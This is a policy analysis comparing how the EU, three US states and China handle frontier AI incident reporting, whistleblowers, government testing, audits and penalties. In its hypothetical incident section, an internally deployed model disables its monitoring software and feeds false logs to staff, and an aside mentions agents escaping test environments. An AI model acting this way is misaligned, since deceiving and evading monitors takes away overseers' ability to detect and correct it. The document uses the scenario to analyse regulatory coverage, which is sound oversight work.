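| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
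| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police; provincial CAC office |
| China, 2023 measures | Illegal content or misuse of a generative AI service | "Promptly" | Competent authorities |

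The EU deadlines in the table bind only providers that follow the Code. The Act itself requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline.

The American definition leaves out some events that most people would expect it to include. If a gang stole a frontier model's weights and announced that it would use them to attack hospitals, the theft wouldn't be a critical safety incident, on a literal reading, until someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule wouldn't apply either, because it covers only events that already meet the definition. An AI-run cyberattack that cost a bank $400 million and injured nobody would also fall outside the definition, because the loss is below $1 billion. A signatory to the EU's Code would have to report either event within five days.

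The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). If engineers found strong evidence on day 1 but took until day 20 to confirm it, the report would be due by day 4 in New York, while in California the developer could argue that it had until day 35.

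*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the shorter deadline as another sign that New York has its own standard. A developer that operates in several states will probably prepare every report to meet the shortest deadline.

European reports contain much more information. A signatory's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the response. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related pattern of near misses. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose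 AI models*.

California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. The form doesn't require an explanation of why the safeguards failed, so officials may have to ask for one.

Makers of high-risk AI systems in the EU have a separate duty to report incidents under Article 73. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty excludes general-purpose models. If a fault in the underlying model caused a hospital's diagnostic system to harm a patient, the maker of the system and the provider of the model might both have to report it.

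### China's deadlines and emergency plans

China's one-hour and four-hour deadlines come from the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. The rules cover network operators in general, including AI companies, and apply when an incident harms networks, data or the services that run on them. They suit a data breach or an outage better than a model that has started to behave dangerously.

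The rules specific to AI have vaguer deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two such rules. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures, a provider that finds illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Providers of deepfake services have a similar duty and must also keep records.

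China has added AI to its national emergency planning, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as needing monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

TC260 followed with a guide for generative AI services, which it issued in final form that September. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and into four levels of severity. It also recommends automated, real-time monitoring of what goes into a model and what comes out. The company's work follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law:

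1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

The guide is not binding. Zhang and colleagues propose using developers' safety frameworks in the first two phases, with tests for dangerous capabilities at set intervals. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The comparison is fair, but companies also need to give early warning of danger, and China's AI rules don't clearly require them to report a dangerous capability that hasn't yet caused damage.

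### An incident in which nobody is hurt

Imagine a large frontier developer that uses a new model only inside the company, to write code and run experiments. Over a weekend, the model disables the software that monitors it and feeds false logs to the staff on duty. Engineers discover this at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027. Nobody is hurt, and the model has touched nothing outside the company. (Real agents did escape test environments in 2026, with effects on other companies.)

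In the American states, only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply. The false logs look like deception. If the model had switched off a monitoring program that was slowing it down, without hiding this, the developer could argue that the model had deceived nobody. The incident also happened during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke it.

It is hard to tell whether the model's conduct shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer makes the first judgement. It might reason that the model deceived its monitors only to finish a task and had no access to anything dangerous. A more cautious developer would reason that a model able to deceive its monitors once could do so again when the potential harm is greater. The second argument fits the law's purpose better, but the text doesn't make clear which is correct.

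If the incident qualifies, the developer must report it to DIGIT in New York, and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January. It must also report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 19 January. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply, because nobody is in imminent danger. If the engineers had made the same discovery in early December 2026, only California's duty would have been in force.

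The AI Office might not learn of the incident for weeks. The incident caused none of the harms in Article 3(49), and under Recital 97 of the Act, a model used for purely internal processes generally doesn't count as being on the market. If the Code does cover the model, and the model broke through access controls, a signatory might have to report this as a serious cybersecurity breach by 9 January.

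Otherwise the event is at most a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but if the developer sells a similar model in the EU, the near miss could undermine the developer's case that the released model is safe. If it does, the developer would have to update that model's report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

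In China, the developer probably wouldn't have to tell anyone. The 2023 measures don't cover internal use, and an incident without damage is unlikely to be graded "relatively major".

### Regular reports on internal use

California and New York also require large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even when nothing has gone wrong. By default, they must do this every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York DIGIT has to agree to it. Illinois requires similar summaries.

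These summaries are the main way a state can learn about a powerful model before its release. But the duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer's safety framework limits this loophole, because it must describe how the developer assesses internal use, and the developer must then follow it.

In New York, DIGIT may also pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but it doesn't mention sharing the summaries, which only staff with a specific need may see.

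### Monitoring after release

The EU's Code has the most detailed rules on monitoring a model in use. A signatory must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, to check whether the risk is still acceptable. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. A signatory that runs its own products on the model must monitor it there too.

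Signatories must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and the firms that build on the model how to report incidents, either to the signatory or directly to the AI Office. Through direct reports, the AI Office can learn of incidents that a signatory has missed or kept quiet about.

The signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no more dangerous than a suitable reference model. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

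Monitoring is much harder for open-weight models, because the provider can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The provider has to rely on public traces such as malware and forum posts, which appear only after someone has misused the model.

SB 53 has no equivalent list, so a large developer can choose how closely to monitor its models. China's basic security standard covers monitoring after launch, but mostly for the kinds of harmful content the filing also covers.

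### Whistleblowers

If a company decides not to report an incident, an employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator about it. California bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who disclose what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. These employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act.

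Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers see the reports each quarter, except those about themselves. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois copied most of these protections but not this rule on proof.

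The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who noticed the false logs in the imagined incident might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but it may not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports.

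The EU relies on its general Whistleblower Directive, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act. The Directive protects a wider group than California's law does, including contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go public. But it protects only reports of breaches, whereas California's law also protects reports of danger. The difference may be small in practice, since a provider that leaves a serious systemic risk unaddressed is probably in breach of Article 55.

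The Code itself adds little legal protection for whistleblowers, because it lists not retaliating against them only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Its drafters considered existing protections too limited and asked in July 2025 for a dedicated whistleblowing channel at the AI Office, which opened one that November.

China appears to have no whistleblower law specific to AI. The 2023 measures let users complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, and the Cybersecurity Law requires authorities to keep the identity of people who report threats confidential. Neither gives an AI company's safety staff protection against dismissal comparable to California's.

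### Secrecy and under-reporting

No authority appears to have published a count of the AI incident reports it received in 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, with anonymised and combined figures. New York's reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's are due by 1 January 2029. Until then, when outsiders hear of few incidents, they can't tell whether few happened or few were reported.

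There are good reasons to suspect that developers under-report incidents. The developer usually holds all the evidence, and terms such as "materially increased" give it room to decide that an event doesn't qualify. A report may also invite a lawsuit. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties. The EU's Code recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this principle will hold in practice. SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

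All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislators reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report on how a model deceived its monitors could help someone build a model that does the same, and a report on stolen weights could show others how to steal them. Developers are also likely to write more frankly if they don't expect their reports to be made public.

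The case for secrecy is strongest before the developer has fixed a flaw. Other developers may have the same flaw, but the state laws don't list them among the bodies that can receive a report. Combined figures won't help them much, and because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous. It would be better for the agencies to send other developers a technical warning, without the company's name, as soon as it is safe.

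## Government testing and independent audits

Regulators learn about a model mostly from its developer, through safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. An outsider can check this information only by testing the model or reading the company's records, and the developer controls access to both. The European Commission can demand that access, while US federal agencies can only ask for it. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. Chinese officials have a broad right to inspect public AI services, though they seem to use it mainly to control content.

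### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

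The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right because he represents providers that deal with the Office. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Another asked about security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

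These requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little misleading. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request. But Christoph explains that a model provider can be fined for ignoring a request under Article 91.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. The panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and must set out the facts and its reasons. The panel itself can't demand anything from a developer, and the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests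 and safeguards.

The Act says little about what access means, beyond programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for:

- access through a programming interface (API)
- internal access, up to every level that the provider gives its own employees
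- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators interact with the model

The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. It can also set a minimum speed for queries. Without one, a provider could technically comply while allowing one query a minute, and a test of 10,000 queries would take a week. The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' work. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

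These powers may not apply before a model's release. The Act excludes pre-release research and development, so a provider could argue that Article 92 doesn't yet cover a model that only its own staff use.

Access was also a problem before August, while the Commission still had to rely on providers' goodwill. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to obtain some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 since August, so it is unclear how quickly a reluctant provider would comply.

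The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, or find other experts through an open call or public procurement. For each expert, it must consider:

- any owners, managers, staff or resources shared with a developer
- contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission

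Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

### Federal testing by invitation

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all five major American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

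By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. This access is good and comes earlier than any the EU can clearly demand.

But a developer can withdraw voluntary access. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on it, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly decided not to give the institute their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

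President Trump created another voluntary route with an executive order on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns models with advanced hacking abilities and works as follows:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberspace.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
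3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer together select the partners that will get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. If a model is released in stages, as Mythos was, agencies could therefore start testing it months before ordinary customers can use it. News reports, including CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, instead describe the 30 days as access before public release.

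The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version because he thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China. That draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

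*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless describes significant institutional structure behind the voluntary process. This seems right, because Congress could later make the same process compulsory. A House bill introduced in November would require NSA reviews before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

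The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release test results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Outsiders can't check whether the tests were demanding or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

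The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from developers. They could check the NSA's work without making the benchmark public. Keeping it private would make sense if publishing it helped developers train models specifically to pass it.

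A more basic limit is that the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify under the order. CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks, but under its separate agreements.

### Audits in Illinois and a test centre in New York

The Paypers calls Illinois's yearly audits "safety compliance audits", so the auditor won't judge whether a model is safe enough. The audits could still be valuable. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the best evidence about the safeguards was in OpenAI's own records. An auditor who reads such records every year could find a missing safeguard without waiting for a watchdog's accusation or a lawsuit.

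The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will help DIGIT review frameworks, will also test the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems. However, the RAISE Act doesn't appear to give the centre a right to access developers' systems. Unless DIGIT can secure more access through its rules, the centre will have to work with public products, open-weight models and whatever companies agree to share.

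### Inspections and outside tests in China

Chinese authorities can inspect generative AI services under Article 19 of the 2023 measures, which requires providers to cooperate, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials the necessary technical and data support. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential. In principle, the CAC could use this article to investigate a public chatbot's hacking ability, but the measures don't require it to, and its filing reviews rely mostly on results the company supplies.

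Other organisations do most of the known testing for severe risks. CAICT, a state think tank, and Concordia AI, which is not a government body, do not appear to have a legal power to demand access to models. They often don't need one, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

The European Commission could likewise download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without a formal decision, though this takes substantial hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The Commission also couldn't learn from the weights how the developer tested the model, what it found or who approved the release.

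### Why access decides what an audit can find

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims from public information alone. A published test result rarely shows the exact conditions of the test, whether the conclusion holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Some of the missing details should stay secret, so the paper proposes that independent auditors examine them in confidence and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

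The hypothetical programming model from the earlier sections, which its provider tested for hacking ability and weak safeguards, shows how much outside testing depends on access.

| What evaluators can use | What they could establish | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product | How often attackers get past the safeguards | What the model can do without them |
| A version that doesn't refuse | How many simulated company networks it can take over | How much more it could do after further training |
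| The weights, with permission to retrain | How capable a thief could make it | Whether the provider hid worse results |
| Test logs, release records and staff interviews | Whether the provider tested as it claimed, and why it released the model | Records that someone forged or destroyed |

Evaluators can miss serious mistakes if the test results show only an AI agent's final output. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, points out that an agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process.

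Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
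- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

The EU has the strongest powers by this measure. Article 92 covers the first three kinds of access in the table, and Article 91 covers the documents in the fourth. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). CAISI often gets a version of a model without safeguards, but its agreements focus on what models can do rather than how companies make decisions. The value of an Illinois audit will depend on which records the auditor sees.

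The paper also stresses that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Illinois's yearly audits could easily miss a model that a developer released and replaced between two visits. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

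Developers reasonably object that deep access increases the number of people who could steal or leak the weights. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. On-site inspection is well tested in other industries. An AI summary is a weaker solution for now, because the auditor would have to trust the summary as well as the company.

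### Independence and the shortage of evaluators

An auditor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient with them. The paper therefore recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from picking the most lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also recommends other ways to pay for audits and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so they could gain from more auditing, but the proposals would also restrict their employers.

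Developers have considerable control over outside evaluators because they can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. Signatories to the EU's Code also choose their own independent evaluators. The Commission's power to appoint experts under Article 92 is a useful check on those choices.

Strict independence rules can exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that make them. Under the EU's regulation, the Commission must take an expert's recent contracts into account, but they don't automatically rule the expert out.

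In April, the US government pushed Collin Burns out of his job running CAISI after four days. Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration.

Government testers also need independence from politicians. AP reported in November that CAISI, which the government had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Without published reports, outsiders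 would struggle to tell whether officials had done this.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has turned to a private company for help building tests. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models tested often identified a question as potentially harmful but answered it anyway. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train on it, which makes the government partly dependent on a contractor's work.

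The AI Office has more people, but not many for its task. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, June). The Next Web counted 36 in the unit in July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article drawing on Politico, gave 37. AP wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but this may refer to the existing team, since the figure is so close to the others.

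The Code's drafters expected at most 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. With 15, a unit of 40 would have fewer than three people for each provider. These officials have to read the model reports, follow up incidents and run any evaluations. Outside experts can help, but Christoph says the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own staff. Illinois's audits will add to the demand for these experts in 2028.

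Hiring has been slow. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. EU pay scales can't compete with AI companies' salaries, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. At least two of the Office's staff left for Britain's institute in 2025, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported.

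The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Starting from about 40, the Commission would need to add roughly 40 people a year for three years. That would be hard at its current pay, but the Commission could add some of that capacity sooner by appointing outside experts for particular evaluations, as the new regulation allows.

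## Fines, corrective orders and market bans

If an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, the European Commission can order its provider to fix or withdraw it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In California, New York and Illinois, the state attorney general can sue for penalties, but these are small for a large developer. Chinese fines for cybersecurity breaches are also small, though officials there can shut a service down.

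### What the Commission can order

The Commission prefers to begin informally. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, and may turn to its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. The European Commission's *Article 93* then offers four options, from mildest to most severe:

1. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office discusses the problem with the provider.
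2. **Binding commitments.** If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
3. **Required measures.** The Commission tells the provider to comply with certain duties or to mitigate a systemic risk.
4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The provider has to limit access to the model or take it off the market.

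The Commission doesn't have to follow these steps in order. The dialogue is optional, and the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act without first requesting any measure. Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can require new safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Read literally, Article 93 lets the Commission withdraw a model without such an evaluation, although a court would probably consider withdrawal disproportionate if a milder measure would be enough.

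The European Commission's July 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The Commission therefore can't use this power against a dangerous model whose provider seems to have followed the rules. A provider might also challenge the power itself, because a temporary ban arguably falls outside the "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" that the Commission was to set out under the Act.

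None of these orders can reach the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### How large an EU fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same cap applies to four kinds of conduct:

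- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignoring a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- not carrying out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such cap. A chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* suggests that the figure came from Article 99(5), which sets that cap for giving misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

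The difference matters because a lower cap for withholding information would give firms a reason to hide evidence. A firm with €40 billion in turnover could have been fined at most €400 million for withholding test records that would have supported a fine of €1.2 billion. With a single cap, the fine for withholding them could be just as large.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* reads "turnover" as the whole corporate group's turnover, so a conglomerate couldn't reduce the fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. The €15 million figure is the higher of the two for any firm with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it, though the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

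The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model provider yet. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests the first fine could take a while. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta under that law but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

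### Penalties and court orders in the American states

California allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly set the same maximums as New York and added a penalty for failing to have the yearly audit.

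Legislators had considered much larger sums. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. For a model that cost $500 million in compute, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

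Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for breaches of their acts. California's act has no such clause, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that covered employees there can sue over retaliation, ask for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and recover their lawyers' fees.

None of the three penalty clauses mentions an injunction against a dangerous model. New York's legislators did include injunctions in a social media law, where the New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies* says that a court may enjoin a company that breaks the law. But the AI laws leave other legal remedies intact, so an attorney general can still seek a court order under other laws. California is seeking one against OpenAI in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and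 Other Equitable Relief*.

California also used other laws against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. In January 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that the company stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). No state appears to have collected a penalty under a frontier AI law.

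New York and Illinois will come closest to a market ban in January 2027, when they start barring unregistered large developers. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes developers that don't register pay only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid contribution to DIGIT's costs. Registration also doesn't depend on how dangerous a developer's model is.

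### Warnings, summonses and closures in China

Chinese authorities often start with a *yuetan*, in which they summon a company's managers and tell them what to correct. It isn't formally a penalty, but a company that needs the CAC's acceptance for its next product has good reason to comply. Under Article 21 of the 2023 measures, authorities apply the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

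China's amended Cybersecurity Law makes fines easier to impose and much larger. Bird & Bird's *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law* explains that authorities can now penalise a violation before it has serious consequences, and that penalties rise in steps with the harm. Fines for companies that mishandle illegal content rose from RMB 100,000–500,000 to RMB 500,000–2 million. Authorities can also close an app and, for some violations, suspend a business or revoke its licence.

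The heaviest fine for neglecting general security duties is RMB 10 million, about $1.43 million, according to the Library of Congress. It applies to operators of critical infrastructure whose failures have especially grave consequences. For other network operators, which would include most AI companies, the maximum is RMB 2 million.

China can also fine the managers and other staff directly responsible for mishandling illegal content up to RMB 200,000 each (roughly $29,000). These personal fines are likely to make employees more careful. Article 101 and the American penalty clauses apply only to the developer, which can treat a fine as a business expense.

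Chinese regulators can take severe measures against a company, as they did with the ride-hailing company Didi. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app during a data security investigation. A year later it fined the company RMB 8.026 billion, about $1.2 billion, under the Cybersecurity Law and two data protection laws. The app returned to the stores only in January 2023. The case was about personal data and national security, but Chinese authorities don't appear to have publicly penalised a developer over a model's dangerous capabilities. No Chinese rule in force clearly limits those capabilities, so it would be hard to identify a breach.

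### One firm under each system

Take a developer with 40 billion in annual turnover, and treat euros and dollars as equal for simplicity.

| Sanction | Maximum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine | 1.2 billion | 3% |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | 3 million | 0.0075% |
| China, critical infrastructure operator | 1.43 million | 0.0036% |
| California, any violation | 1 million | 0.0025% |
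| China, other network operator | 0.29 million | 0.0007% |

California's maximum penalty of 1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of the firm's turnover, while the EU maximum of 1.2 billion equals 11 days. To match that, California would need to prove 1,200 violations and win the full penalty for each.

SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. For example, if a firm's framework promises that every frontier model will have a filter against cyberattacks, and the firm leaves the filter off three models for 90 days, it is unclear how many violations the firm has committed.

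| What counts as one violation | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broken promise | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each model on each day | 270 | $270 million | $808 million |

The New York figures assume a fine of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If violations are counted daily, New York's maximum is about 2% of the firm's turnover, close to the EU's maximum.

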